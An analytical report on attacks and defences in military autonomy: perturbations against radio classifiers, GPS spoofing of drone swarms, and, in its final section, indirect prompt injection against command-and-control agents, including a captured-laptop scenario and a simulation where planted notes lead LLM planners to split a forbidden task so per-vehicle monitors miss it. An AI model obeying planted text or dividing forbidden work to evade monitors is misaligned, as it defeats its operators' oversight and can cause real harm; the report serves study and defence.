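The LoRa packets travelled two metres across a room with a clear line of sight, but Ma and colleagues added the perturbations on a computer, to the processed picture of frequencies that the network takes as input. A real attacker would have to find a radio signal that produces the same changes after the receiver has synchronised, corrected and converted it, and such a signal may not exist at the stated power. Sadeghi and Larsson also added their perturbations to stored data. Flowers and colleagues describe some of their attacks as over the air, but they simulated the transmission, with noise and small frequency errors. Kim and colleagues simulated fading paths. The attack success rates are therefore better evidence about the classifiers than about what a jammer could achieve in the field.

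Researchers have tested attacks on related tasks with radio hardware. Ma and colleagues cite work on over-the-air attacks against Wi-Fi positioning. *SATversary* (2025) studies satellite transmitter fingerprinting and includes attacks that replay genuine messages through software-defined radios, whose waveforms a program controls. The attacker's hardware adds its own distortions to each replayed message. A model trained to recognise a single transmitter easily distinguished the replayed messages from the real ones, even when they came from radios absent from its training data. *SATversary* also tests a more sophisticated attack that uses gradients to imitate the fingerprint.

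### Hiding one's own transmissions

A transmitter can also perturb its own signal to mislead an enemy who is listening. The two parts then leave the same antenna and travel along the same path, so the formula becomes

$$r = H_t(x+\delta) + n$$

When a sender adds a perturbation to its own signal to conceal it from a classifier, the path weakens and shifts both together, and the sender controls their timing exactly. This removes two of the main difficulties of interfering with someone else's signal, so concealment looks more practical. The sender still has to know something about the enemy's classifier and keep the message readable for friendly receivers.

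Flowers and colleagues measured how the perturbation affected bit errors at the friendly receiver. When a BPSK signal was more than 15 dB above the noise, a perturbation with 40% of its power reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to about zero without noticeably increasing errors. On a noisier link, with a perturbation at −8 dB, the sender needed about 2 dB more power, or roughly 60%, to keep the same error rate. A modulation with more phases needed about 4 dB more. Extra power also makes a transmitter easier to detect and locate, so a unit that protects its messages this way might reveal its position.

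Noise sometimes undid the deception. In one BPSK example, noise with half the perturbation's power was enough to make the classifier correct on average. Other examples stayed misclassified, so an eavesdropper can't rely on adding noise to recover the correct label.

Most receivers also filter out frequencies outside the band they want. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested how this filtering affects a perturbation at −20 dB. The team, from China's National University of Defense Technology, used a public dataset with 26 modulations and signals 18 dB above the noise. Four standard methods fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time without a filter but only 41% to 45% of the time with one, because they spread their energy across the whole spectrum. The team's own method, which keeps the perturbation inside the signal's band and changes only the stretches of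 the signal that matter most to the classifier, still succeeded 90% of the time after filtering. The sender knows the band of its own signal, so it can guess the filter fairly well. But Wen and colleagues also assumed the sender has full knowledge of the classifier, and they left unknown classifiers and fading to future work. They did not measure how many errors a friendly receiver would make.

A radar filters more strictly, comparing each echo with a copy of the pulse it sent. This step, called matched filtering, strengthens whatever resembles the pulse. With a pulse of 1,000 independent samples, the echo gains about 30 dB over unrelated noise. It would gain a similar amount over a perturbation that doesn't resemble the pulse, before either reached a classifier placed after the filter. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) studies this problem in networks that recognise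 the type of jamming a radar faces. It argues that existing attacks are hard to keep hidden through this processing and tend to fit the model they were computed on too closely to work on others. Its own attack is designed to transfer better between models while allowing for the radar's processing. Results for modulation classifiers that read raw samples should not be applied to radar without a test that includes this processing.

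### Rejecting and cleaning suspicious signals

One defence lets the classifier decline to answer. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, in *Countermeasures against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, proposed neural rejection as the first defence for modulation classifiers. A neural network turns the signal into a list of features $z$, and a second classifier gives each modulation the score

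$$S(z)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\|z-z_i\|^2}+b$$

The $z_i$ are features of selected training signals, $y_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether that signal has the modulation in question, and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$. The exponentials shrink towards zero far from every $z_i$, so the score approaches $b$. An unfamiliar signal therefore tends to get a low score for every modulation, and the system rejects it if even the highest score is below a threshold.

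*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025), by Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, tests the defence against an attacker who computes a universal perturbation with full knowledge of both classifiers and the threshold. To succeed, a perturbed signal must both get the wrong label and score high enough to escape rejection. With a perturbation as strong as the noise, accuracy was almost 20% higher than for an unprotected network, but the system rejected 10% of the clean signals that it would otherwise have labelled correctly.

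Rejection is most useful when the receiver has another way to identify the signal. An enemy that only wants to keep its messages unread succeeds if the eavesdropper's software rejects them all. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* suggests switching to older statistical methods when the system detects an attack. It gives the classifier a second output that labels each signal as clean or attacked, and trains the network on both kinds. Here too the attacks had to fool both outputs, and the new design did better than neural rejection and a similar network with adversarial training alone. The paper's accuracy measure counts an attacked signal as a success if the system flags it. Half the test signals were attacked, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 50% without identifying any modulation.

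Another approach tries to remove the perturbation. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a network to recover a clean signal from a mixture of signal and random noise. A setting between 0 and 1 sets the proportion of clean signal the network expects, so a lower setting means heavier cleaning. They tested it on 24 modulations with the signal 10 dB above the noise. The table shows the percentage of signals that the classifier labelled correctly after cleaning. The PGD attack adjusts the perturbation in many small steps within a fixed limit, while the C&W attack searches for the smallest change that works.

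| Signals | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.4 |
| PGD, weakest tested | 39.0 | 45.0 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
| PGD, strongest tested | 36.7 | 38.6 | 37.1 | 34.1 |
| C&W, strongest tested | 36.3 | 46.7 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

At a setting of 0.70, the classifier does about as well on attacked signals as on clean ones, but only because the denoiser has damaged both. Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 as a compromise, at which the classifier mislabels three clean signals in ten, a serious drawback if attacks are rare. Adversarial training was even less accurate, at about 64% on clean signals and 32% under the strongest C&W attack, and took twelve times as much computing to train.

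All these figures are for an attacker who ignores the denoiser. An attacker who knew about it could treat the denoiser and classifier as a single network and compute the perturbation against both. Liu and colleagues describe no such attack, so the evidence for denoising is weaker than the evidence for neural rejection, even though some of the denoising scores are high.

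## False positions and messages in drone swarms

Drones in a swarm steer partly by one another's reported positions, so an opponent who falsifies one drone's position can make another drone crash. The first drone sends its false position to its neighbours in correctly formatted and encrypted messages. Nearly all the published evidence comes from simulators, and most of it concerns hand-written controllers.

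### How a swarm steers

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, describe a loop that every drone repeats throughout the flight:

1. It reads its sensors and estimates its own position and velocity.
2. It exchanges these estimates with the other drones by radio.
3. It calculates how far away its neighbours are and how fast they are moving relative to it.
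4. It works out its own next command.

Each drone computes its own command, without a central computer. The command is mainly a sum of three velocities: one towards the goal, one away from obstacles and drones that are too close, and one towards neighbours that have drifted too far away, which keeps the formation together. These velocities often conflict, and designers tune their relative strength until the sum is safe in ordinary flight. Rules like these can still steer the drones even if a language model plans the mission.

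The position in step 1 usually comes from satellite navigation, in which a receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Civil signals carry no proof of where they came from. A spoofer broadcasts stronger counterfeits, and once the receiver follows them, the spoofer controls the position it calculates. Researchers have captured and steered a real unmanned aircraft this way, but complete control is difficult. Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas note in *Breaking the Formation* that the attacker must keep adjusting the false signal in real time as the aircraft responds. Disrupting a swarm may require less control, because a small error in one drone's position can cause damage elsewhere in the swarm.

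### Spoofing one drone to crash another

Take a drone that is about to pass an obstacle on its left, with a neighbour further to the left. (The figures are made up.) Obstacle avoidance pushes the drone right at 1.2 m/s. Cohesion, the pull towards neighbours, draws it left at 0.1 m/s for every metre of separation $s$. Its sideways velocity, counting right as positive, is

$$v = 1.2 - 0.1\,s$$

With the neighbour 4 m away, the drone moves right at 0.8 m/s and clears the obstacle. If spoofing makes the neighbour seem 14 m away, the drone moves left at 0.2 m/s, into the obstacle. The direction changes when the neighbour appears to be 12 m away, so a false shift of 5 m instead of 10 m would only have slowed the drone to 0.3 m/s. Real controllers often steer away harder as the obstacle gets closer, so the drone might still turn away in time, depending on the tuning.

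The drone that crashes has accurate data on its own position, working sensors and software that works as designed. Yao and colleagues call this weakness a swarm propagation vulnerability. They assume an attacker who can spoof only one drone and who knows the control algorithm, the swarm's route and the location of an obstacle. The attacker cannot read or alter the drones' messages or add a drone to the swarm.

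Spoofing only one drone in a swarm is difficult. Yao and colleagues cite work in which a weakened false signal did not capture receivers two metres from the target, but with a signal that weak, the transmitter has to be very close to the target. If a single transmitter reaches the whole swarm, all the drones calculate nearly the same position, which is disruptive but easy to notice.

Yao and colleagues tested two well-known control algorithms in a simulator. Under the Vicsek algorithm, which prioritizes keeping formation, a swarm flew past one obstacle to a point 233.5 m away. Under the Olfati-Saber algorithm, which prioritizes avoiding collisions, a swarm explored a 300 m square with 14 obstacles. The team had no transmitter, so it spoofed one drone in software by adding 5 or 10 m to its position readings. A test succeeded only if a drone other than the spoofed one crashed or stopped making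 progress. No mission had a collision without an attack.

They wrote two programs to search for successful attacks. One of them, SwarmFuzzGraph, represents the swarm as a network, estimates which drone influences the others most, and pairs it with the drone that flies closest to the obstacle. It then adjusts the timing of the spoofing step by step to bring the second drone closer to the obstacle.

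SwarmFuzzBinary tries every pair. It compares a flight without spoofing to one with spoofing throughout. If the second drone passes the obstacle on the right in one flight and on the left in the other, some duration in between should make it hit the obstacle. Let $g(t)$ be the distance by which the drone misses after $t$ seconds of spoofing, positive on the right and negative on the left. The program looks for pairs with

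$$g(0)\,g(T) < 0$$

where $T$ is the longest duration, and then repeatedly halves the interval until $g(t)$ is close to zero. This takes about four times as long as SwarmFuzzGraph but needs no manual tuning.

The table gives the share of 100 simulated missions in which each program found at least one successful attack.

| Algorithm and search program | False shift | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
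|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzGraph | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzGraph | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzBinary | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzBinary | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, SwarmFuzzBinary | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, SwarmFuzzBinary | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

SwarmFuzzGraph's average success rate at finding flaws was 48.8% on the Vicsek algorithm and zero on Olfati-Saber. SwarmFuzzBinary averaged 60.2% on Vicsek and 86.5% on Olfati-Saber. Since SwarmFuzzGraph missed flaws in Olfati-Saber that SwarmFuzzBinary found, a test that finds no flaws does not show that a swarm is safe.

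These figures measure how often a mission has a flaw that a program can find, not how often a real attack would work. The programs could fly the same mission repeatedly, with no wind and every position known, whereas an attacker in the field gets one attempt. Choosing the drones and the timing at random found a flaw in only 8% of missions with five drones and a 10 m shift, compared with 49% for SwarmFuzzGraph. The higher rates for larger swarms may be due more to crowding than to the number of drones, because all the swarms started within the same 50 m range and the larger ones were therefore more crowded.

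Giving collision avoidance priority did not protect the Olfati-Saber swarms. In one case, the false position drew a drone towards an obstacle, where it stopped because its neighbours blocked it. Another drone then flew into the stopped drone. In the Vicsek swarms, the drones flew into the obstacle.

Spoofing can also disrupt a swarm without causing a crash. Ranganathan and colleagues simulated drones that divide an area among themselves, each moving to the centre of its share and then recalculating from everyone's reported positions. They spoofed one drone for one to three rounds. From some starting layouts, spoofing it for a single round more than tripled the time the swarm took to settle. In the worst cases, the drones flew about five times as far in total. Spoofing occasionally made the swarm settle faster, but the final layout could differ, which an attacker might use to leave part of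 the area unwatched.

### Why small drifts escape detection

Satellite receivers are often wrong by several metres even without an attack. Suppose one reading in a hundred is off by more than 5 m, and a detector checks ten readings a second and raises an alarm for any error above 5 m. If the errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Designers therefore set the limit higher, and Yao and colleagues report that most detectors don't flag shifts of less than 10 m. A lone drone can usually tolerate an error of that size, but a drone flying a few metres from its neighbours may not be able to.

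Voting among the drones does not help either. Many methods for finding a faulty member look for a drone that sends conflicting information to different neighbours, but a spoofed drone sends the same wrong position to all of them. An investigator who starts with the wreckage will also be examining a drone that was not itself attacked.

The simulated attacks may still be easier to detect than Yao and colleagues suggest. They shift the position all at once, and a 10 m jump between two readings implies an impossible speed. Software that compares satellite positions with the drone's motion sensors could reject it. To avoid this, an attacker would have to build up the error gradually. In simulations in Park and Yoo's *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a common autopilot's built-in check raised no alarm when the position drifted at up to 20 cm/s. At that speed, a 10 m error takes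 50 seconds to build up. The successful attacks that SwarmFuzzBinary found lasted about 8 seconds on average for Vicsek and just over one second for Olfati-Saber, so it is unclear how many would still work with a gradual drift.

### Intruding drones

An opponent can exploit the same conflict between velocities without any false data. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2022) sent an extra drone into simulated swarms to push a member back, chase it, fly between two members or herd the group. The extra drone never deliberately hit anything. They counted a mission as failed if a swarm member crashed or the mission took more than about twice its usual time.

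Their program reran each flight with one object removed at a time. If a drone's path changed when the intruder was missing, the intruder had influenced it. The program used these comparisons to spot new behaviour, then tried small variations of any test that produced it. It ran for 24 hours on each of four algorithms and found 42 distinct flaws, all of which the algorithms' developers confirmed.

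One flaw appeared when an intruder and a moving obstacle approached four drones carrying an object on strings. The leader's software added up the velocities away from the intruder, away from the obstacle and towards the goal, and the sum pointed at the obstacle. The leader's sensor readings were all correct, whereas Yao and colleagues' attack exploits a false distance. In both cases, a drone flies into an obstacle because its software adds up velocities that are each sensible on their own.

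Other flaws were ordinary oversights. In one algorithm, the lead drone had no code for avoiding its followers because the developers had assumed it would always fly ahead of them. Another algorithm kept assigning tasks to crashed drones and waiting for them to finish.

Jung and colleagues also wrote fixes, some only a few lines long. In one algorithm, the pull towards the swarm grew so strong with distance that it made a stray drone crash into a wall. They capped the pull and made the push away from walls much stronger. A cap would also help in the worked example, since a pull of at most 1 m/s could never overcome a push of 1.2 m/s. But the fix often left the swarm stuck, so they added a second one that makes the leader wait for stragglers. Together, the fixes added 2% to 11% overhead, depending on the algorithm.

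### What carries over to learned controllers

All of these controllers use rules and weights that people set rather than learned ones, so the crashes are not induced failures in the strict sense. The success rates are not direct evidence about neural networks, and a trained controller has no equivalent of the line of code forgotten in one of the programs.

False distances are also a problem when a neural network processes them. Training only on true positions does not teach a network to discount false ones, and the training must also balance progress against safety. A network may be harder to repair too, because no single line of code caps the pull towards the neighbours. However, developers can train it on false positions in advance.

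Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*. In reinforcement learning, a controller acts in a simulator, and training strengthens the choices that earn a higher reward. Their simulated delivery drones flew along two routes that cross and later merge. Each drone could only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Every drone used a copy of the same neural network, whose inputs were the drone's own satellite position and the positions broadcast by up to five others. The reward penalised getting too close to other drones and changing speed unnecessarily.

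At each one-second step, with probability $R$, the simulator replaced the true traffic picture $S$ with a false one:

$$\tilde S = S - \kappa \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big)$$

Here $V$ is a network's estimate of future reward, $\kappa$ lists the largest error allowed in each value, including 60 m in each direction for position, and $\odot$ multiplies each value separately. The formula moves every value as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the estimate, much like the one-step image attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Training also penalised the controller for acting differently on true and false values, and for departing from what an ordinary controller would do with the true ones. Without the second penalty, the controller performed badly even when all the values were true.

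Zongo and colleagues counted near mid-air collisions, meaning any approach within 100 m. Their hardened controller kept these near zero with up to about 35% of steps corrupted, a modest gain over the ordinary controller, which did so up to about 25%. The difference was larger under heavy corruption: with 95% of steps corrupted, the ordinary controller had about 18 near-collisions per run and the hardened one about 5.

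The corruption was also less persistent than a real attack. Each step was corrupted independently, so at a 35% rate the chance that five steps in a row are all false is $0.35^5$, or about 0.5%. The controller usually received true readings again within a second or two. A real spoofer captures the receiver and smoothly shifts its reported position away from the true one, with no true readings in between. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the advantage they report to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

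The formula selects the false picture that the network rates worst, which may not be the one that leads to the worst action. An attacker who wants two drones to collide might prefer a picture in which the sky looks empty.

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, train several hardened controllers for a single drone and switch between them in flight according to how well each has recently performed. In simulation, this gave shorter paths and fewer conflicts than using one hardened controller. They did not test it on a swarm, where each drone's switching would change the conditions for its neighbours.

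### Drones that send false reports

Encrypted messages show that a drone belongs to the swarm, but a drone that an enemy has taken over can still send false reports with valid keys. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Cooperative Sensing in UAV Swarms Against Conformity-Driven Byzantine Attacks*, modelled a swarm in which a ground station combines the drones' reports of whether something, such as a target, is present. In the model, honest drones also imitate their neighbours, so some of them start reporting the opposite of what they sense.

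Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a sensor is wrong, $\beta$ the number of hostile drones per honest one, and $P_a$ the share of reports that hostile drones reverse. In the long run, the share of honest drones that report the opposite of what they sense is

$$p^*=\frac12+\frac{c\,\beta\,(P_a-\tfrac12)}{1+\beta-c},\qquad c=(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

If sensors are wrong 10% of the time and there is one hostile drone for every two honest ones, $p^*$ is about 69% when the hostile drones always reverse their reports. The sign of the second term depends only on $P_a$. When hostile drones reverse more than half their reports, most honest drones end up misreporting, no matter how few hostile drones there are.

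In simulations with 500 drones, majority voting was right 0.13% of the time when hostile drones reversed 80% of their reports. Weighting drones by reputation did no better, because the ground station updated reputations by comparing each drone's reports with the station's own wrong conclusions. A method that predicted how the misreporting would spread was right 99.95% of the time. When hostile drones reversed only 30% of their reports, all the methods were right more than 99% of the time.

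The claim that the number of hostile drones doesn't matter comes from an odd feature of the model. With no hostile drones, $\beta$ is 0 and $p^*$ is one half, so imitation alone eventually makes the reports worthless. The hostile drones only tip a balance that the rule has already created. With one hostile drone per hundred honest ones, $p^*$ rises to 50.9%. Ren and colleagues note that other ways of sharing information do not have this property, and avoiding such a rule looks like a better defence than correcting for it.

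Their correction also fails if hostile drones reverse exactly half their reports. It relies on the ground station reversing the answers of drones that are reliably wrong. At a reversal rate of 50%, however, the formulas give every report, honest or hostile, a 50% chance of being wrong once the swarm has settled, so the reports contain no information the method can use. Ren and colleagues assume a fixed reversal rate and report accuracy for rates of 30%, 70%, 80% and 100%, but a capable opponent would probably choose a rate near 50%.

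### Measuring the distance between drones

A swarm can check positions without relying on satellites. *GPS-Spoofing Attack Detection Mechanism for UAV Swarms* (2023) proposes that each pair of drones measure the distance between them with short radio pulses. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the satellite positions of two drones and $d_{ij}$ is the measured distance, the swarm raises an alarm when

$$\big|\,\|z_i-z_j\|-d_{ij}\,\big|>\theta$$

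where $\theta$ is a chosen threshold. This is a good answer to the attack that Yao and colleagues describe. If a neighbour 40 m away seems to move 10 m further off, the two distances differ by 10 m. If it seems to move 10 m sideways, they differ by only about 1.2 m, which could fall below the threshold, but a drone in another direction would see a larger difference.

The check fails if the attacker shifts every drone's position by the same amount, because the differences $z_i-z_j$ don't change. Park and Yoo tested a more elaborate detector of this type against such a shift, and it raised an alarm in 1.7% of cases, less than its 5% false-alarm rate. The drones would keep the correct spacing and not collide, but the swarm would fly to the wrong place.

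Producing a common shift takes several synchronised transmitters, but it has been done in an experiment. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) describes GNSS-WASP, an earlier test that used radio hardware against commercial receivers. The attack shifted the apparent positions of two receivers about 10 m apart while preserving their apparent separation to within an average of 0.97 m.

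The new detector that Park and Yoo propose exploits the fact that the transmitters are much closer than satellites. Radio waves spread out in spheres. A drone at a distance $q$ from the centre of the swarm, measured across the signal's path, receives a signal from a transmitter $d$ away slightly late, as if it had travelled further by

$$\Delta \approx \frac{q^2}{2d}$$

Wavefront curvature adds 20 cm to a signal's path to a drone 45 m from the swarm's centre if the transmitter is 5 km away, but only about a twentieth of a millimetre if the signal comes from a satellite 20,000 km away. The attacker can delay a signal, but the delay is the same for every drone, so the differences between drones remain. In simulation, 16 drones in straight flight detected the attack in 13% to 60% of ten-second periods. During a turn in formation, drones with precise receivers detected it every time. An attacker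 can avoid detection by moving the transmitters further away, but the distance needed grows with the square of the swarm's width, so spreading the swarm out makes this much harder.

Detecting an attack doesn't give the drones their true positions. Abima, Bashir and colleagues (2026), in *A survey on GNSS spoofing attacks on UAV swarms*, identify the delay between detecting an attack and countering it as a major weakness of current defences. Park and Yoo give some drones an independent position, for instance from a camera that recognises landmarks, and locate the others from measured distances between drones. In a simulation with a false drift of about 10 m, this located the drones without cameras with a median error of 0.39 m. When only three drones had independent positions, the error for the furthest drones grew from 14.5 m in a swarm of 16 to 37.2 m in a swarm of 128. The independent positions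 can also drift, and an attacker who moves the swarm slowly enough can hide within that drift.

Encrypted military satellite signals are a more direct defence, because an attacker without the key cannot generate valid ones. An attacker may still be able to jam genuine signals, or record them and rebroadcast them late. Putting keys in every attack drone is also risky, because armies lose many of these drones, sometimes intact. The attacks described here assume civil signals, so their success rates should not be applied to a swarm with military receivers.

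Measuring distances is the best supported of these defences against the spoofing of a single drone, because the false satellite signal does not affect the measurements. Hardened training might help a controller cope with undetected errors, but it can't supply the drone's true position.

### Flight tests and the war in Ukraine

Few of these experiments involved real drones. Jung and colleagues reproduced several of their crashes in a laboratory with four small drones and an intruder, which makes theirs the best physical evidence of a flaw in swarm control. The GNSS-WASP experiment used real transmitters and receivers but did not test a swarm controller. The studies of propagation, area coverage, hardened learning and false reports were simulations. A flight test would add wind, late messages and motion-sensor readings that conflict with the false position. Some of these would help the defender,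 but wind and late messages could also cause crashes.

Yao and colleagues mention a drone show in Hong Kong where jamming made 46 drones crash. The case shows that losing satellite navigation can bring down many drones at once, but it doesn't show that a false position spread from one drone to another.

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that anyone has spoofed a coordinated swarm in war. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because armies rarely explain how they brought a drone down, and the wreckage of a spoofed swarm might look much like that of a jammed one.

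Interference with individual drones is routine. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes its growing role on both sides. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026) describes Lima, a Ukrainian system that jams and spoofs satellite navigation. Software can easily recognise a jump to another continent as false, unlike a hidden drift of a few metres, but the drone then has to navigate without satellites.

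Russia's reported methods come closer to steering the drones. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Lithuania described how Russia was directing Ukrainian drones into NATO members' territory. If those drones were flying preset routes and not steering by their neighbours, the case shows that false positions can divert aircraft in war, but it does not test the rules that drones in a swarm follow.

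Both sides are also reducing their dependence on satellite navigation. Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) reports that Russia's Geran drones can navigate by stored images, as Ukraine's long-range drones do. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes groups of cargo drones that fly to a chosen point without GPS. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of using them. The system plans the group's routes in advance so that the drones don't collide, and an operator takes over each one in the final minutes.

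A false satellite signal should have no effect on such a group, which differs from the kind of swarm that Yao and colleagues attacked. The drones still rely on secure communications that an enemy can try to jam, so the ministry goes too far in calling them invulnerable to electronic warfare. Russia's V2U drones coordinate by visual markings, so they avoid the problem of jammed communications too. To mislead them, an opponent might have to copy the markings onto its own drone and fly it into the group.

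## Planted text in command-and-control agents

A command-and-control agent reads reports in place of staff officers, and the enemy writes some of those reports. If one contains an instruction, the agent may carry it out as if its user had given it. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no gradients or transmitter, only a way to place text where the agent will later read it.

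### Why a model can obey a document

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software around the model joins everything it needs into one sequence: the developer's standing instructions $s$, the user's request $u$ and any documents $d$ that a search has returned. The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token,

$$P(t_{k+1}\mid s,\,u,\,d,\,t_1,\dots,t_k)$$

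where $t_1,\dots,t_k$ are the tokens of the answer so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. A sentence in $d$ can change these probabilities just as a sentence in $u$ can. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and training produces only a tendency. Nothing in the calculation prevents a line in a document from acting as an order.

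In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone points out that programming languages keep instructions separate from data. A program can refer to a file without the computer treating the file's contents as instructions. Older software sometimes failed to do this, for instance when attackers typed database commands into web forms and the software ran them. Developers largely fixed this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but a language model receives instructions and data through the same input.

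In direct prompt injection, the attacker types an instruction into the model's input window. In indirect injection, the attacker puts it in a web page, file or message that the model will read while working for someone else. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Freestone notes that researchers disagree about whether prompt injection is a kind of jailbreaking or the reverse.

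A jailbreak has to get past a model's refusal, but a planted instruction may involve only a routine task, such as leaving a depot off a list. Training against harmful requests therefore gives little protection. An enemy can seldom enter prompts directly on a headquarters network, which makes indirect injection the main military concern. Malicious prompts can also spread, and Freestone cites research in which one copied itself from agent to agent, much like a computer virus.

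### From a captured laptop to a tool call

A hypothetical case shows how the text could travel.

1. An enemy supply unit leaves a laptop at a position it expects to lose. Among genuine fuel records is a passage addressed to any software that processes them.
2. Soldiers recover the laptop. Software extracts and translates the text and files it in an intelligence database as a captured document. An intercepted radio message could enter the same database once software had transcribed it.
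3. Two days later, an officer asks an agent to plan drone reconnaissance of the enemy's supply routes. The agent searches the database for passages close in meaning to the request. The planted passage comes up because the enemy filled it with the right place names.
4. The software adds the passage to the officer's request as a note. The label "captured document" may come with it, but to the model the label is just a few more tokens.
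5. The model takes the passage as guidance and drafts a plan that sends the drones down a different road.
6. The model issues a tool call, a structured request that names a drone, a sector and a sensor. The receiving program checks that the drone exists, that the sector lies in the area of operations and that the sensor is authorised. The request passes.

An officer who reviews the plan sees an ordinary reconnaissance task. Nothing prompts the officer to ask about the neglected road, just as nothing flags a truck that a detector has missed.

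Planting text that works is difficult. The enemy has to guess what officers will ask, which passages the search will return and what the agent can do, and probably never learns whether the attempt worked. However, the text takes little effort to write, and the same passage can go into a hundred documents. The enemy could also plant false information, such as an invented depot, but armies have long experience of false documents. A human analyst who found an instruction to the reader in an enemy's fuel records would not obey it, and would probably report it as unusual.

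### What armed forces have deployed

Much of the known military use of language models is office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The portal may handle sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can also use it for tasks such as filling in travel forms. Planted text could make such a tool leak a file or distort a summary, but a person would have to act on the result before any unit moved.

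Other tools are closer to operations. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, relays a report that agents from a programme called Thunderforge are helping staff at the US Pacific and European commands to plan missions and build simulations. In an independent test, planning teams finished their analysis of a mission 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The figure should be treated with some caution, because the item also promotes an e-book from Scale AI, which sells such systems. The e-book lists adversarial manipulation among the risks. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a tool that would use agents directly in targeting. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that more than 100,000 people use Maven, the Pentagon's main software for combining intelligence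 and finding targets. That number doesn't show how many rely on a language model. According to Freestone, soldiers in Ukraine have typed questions into a Palantir phone app that uses one.

As publicly described, the planning and targeting tools suggest plans and options, and people give the orders. Agents in the US Army's Project Griffin would take actions themselves, though only on computer networks. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) describes the project as a pilot for which the Army is still seeking suppliers. The agents would read data from the Army's network sensors and take defensive action, at first together with a human operator. The Army wants adjustable confidence thresholds, a record of every action, an undo function and a master switch that stops pending actions within seconds. An Army official warned that vulnerable agents would leave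 the network more exposed than before.

That warning is well founded, because a network-defence agent has to read what intruders leave behind, including file names, account names and email subjects that they chose themselves. Any of these could carry an instruction. The undo function would help if an agent cut off a healthy server, but it could not reverse a strike.

Marine Corps Times quotes current and former officers who expect enemies to try prompt injection. Liav Caspi, formerly of an Israeli cyberwarfare unit, compares it to "having a spy in your ranks" and advises limiting the data an assistant can access. The demonstrations in the article are civilian. In one, a researcher hid commands in an online document about horses, and OpenAI's browser agent followed them when a user asked it to analyze the document. None of the sources cited here describes a confirmed prompt injection against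 a military system, but, as with spoofed swarms, this is only weak evidence that none has happened.

### A reconnaissance swarm that splits a forbidden task

The closest published test of a military case is a simulation in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026). Three drones and a ground vehicle watch two sectors. Their orders forbid them to enter a certain zone, or to assemble or transmit a complete intelligence profile of a protected facility without approval from command. On each vehicle, a language model turns the orders into structured actions, and conventional software does the driving or flying.

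During the mission, one drone retrieves an intelligence note that the enemy has planted. The planners treat it as guidance and divide the forbidden work into actions that are each allowed on their own. One vehicle records the facility's coordinates, another takes pictures, a third collects data on its communications and the fourth maps the access routes. A conventional task allocator accepts only commands in a fixed format, so it would have ignored or rejected the note, but it also lacks the ability to interpret free text that makes language models useful here.

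Every vehicle has a monitor, a program that compares its actions with written rules. Let $C_a$ be the set of things that vehicle $a$ has collected about the facility within a given time. Each vehicle's monitor sees only its own $C_a$, which contains one harmless item. A separate mission monitor combines them:

$$C_1\cup C_2\cup C_3\cup C_4=\{\text{coordinates, imagery, communications, access routes}\}$$

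It reports a violation when the combined set contains all four items and no commander has authorised the collection. The same logic applies to radio emissions. If four vehicles send 300 bytes each, every vehicle stays under an individual limit of 500 bytes, but their total of 1,200 exceeds a swarm limit of 900. If only two vehicles split the same total, each would send 600 bytes and exceed its own limit.

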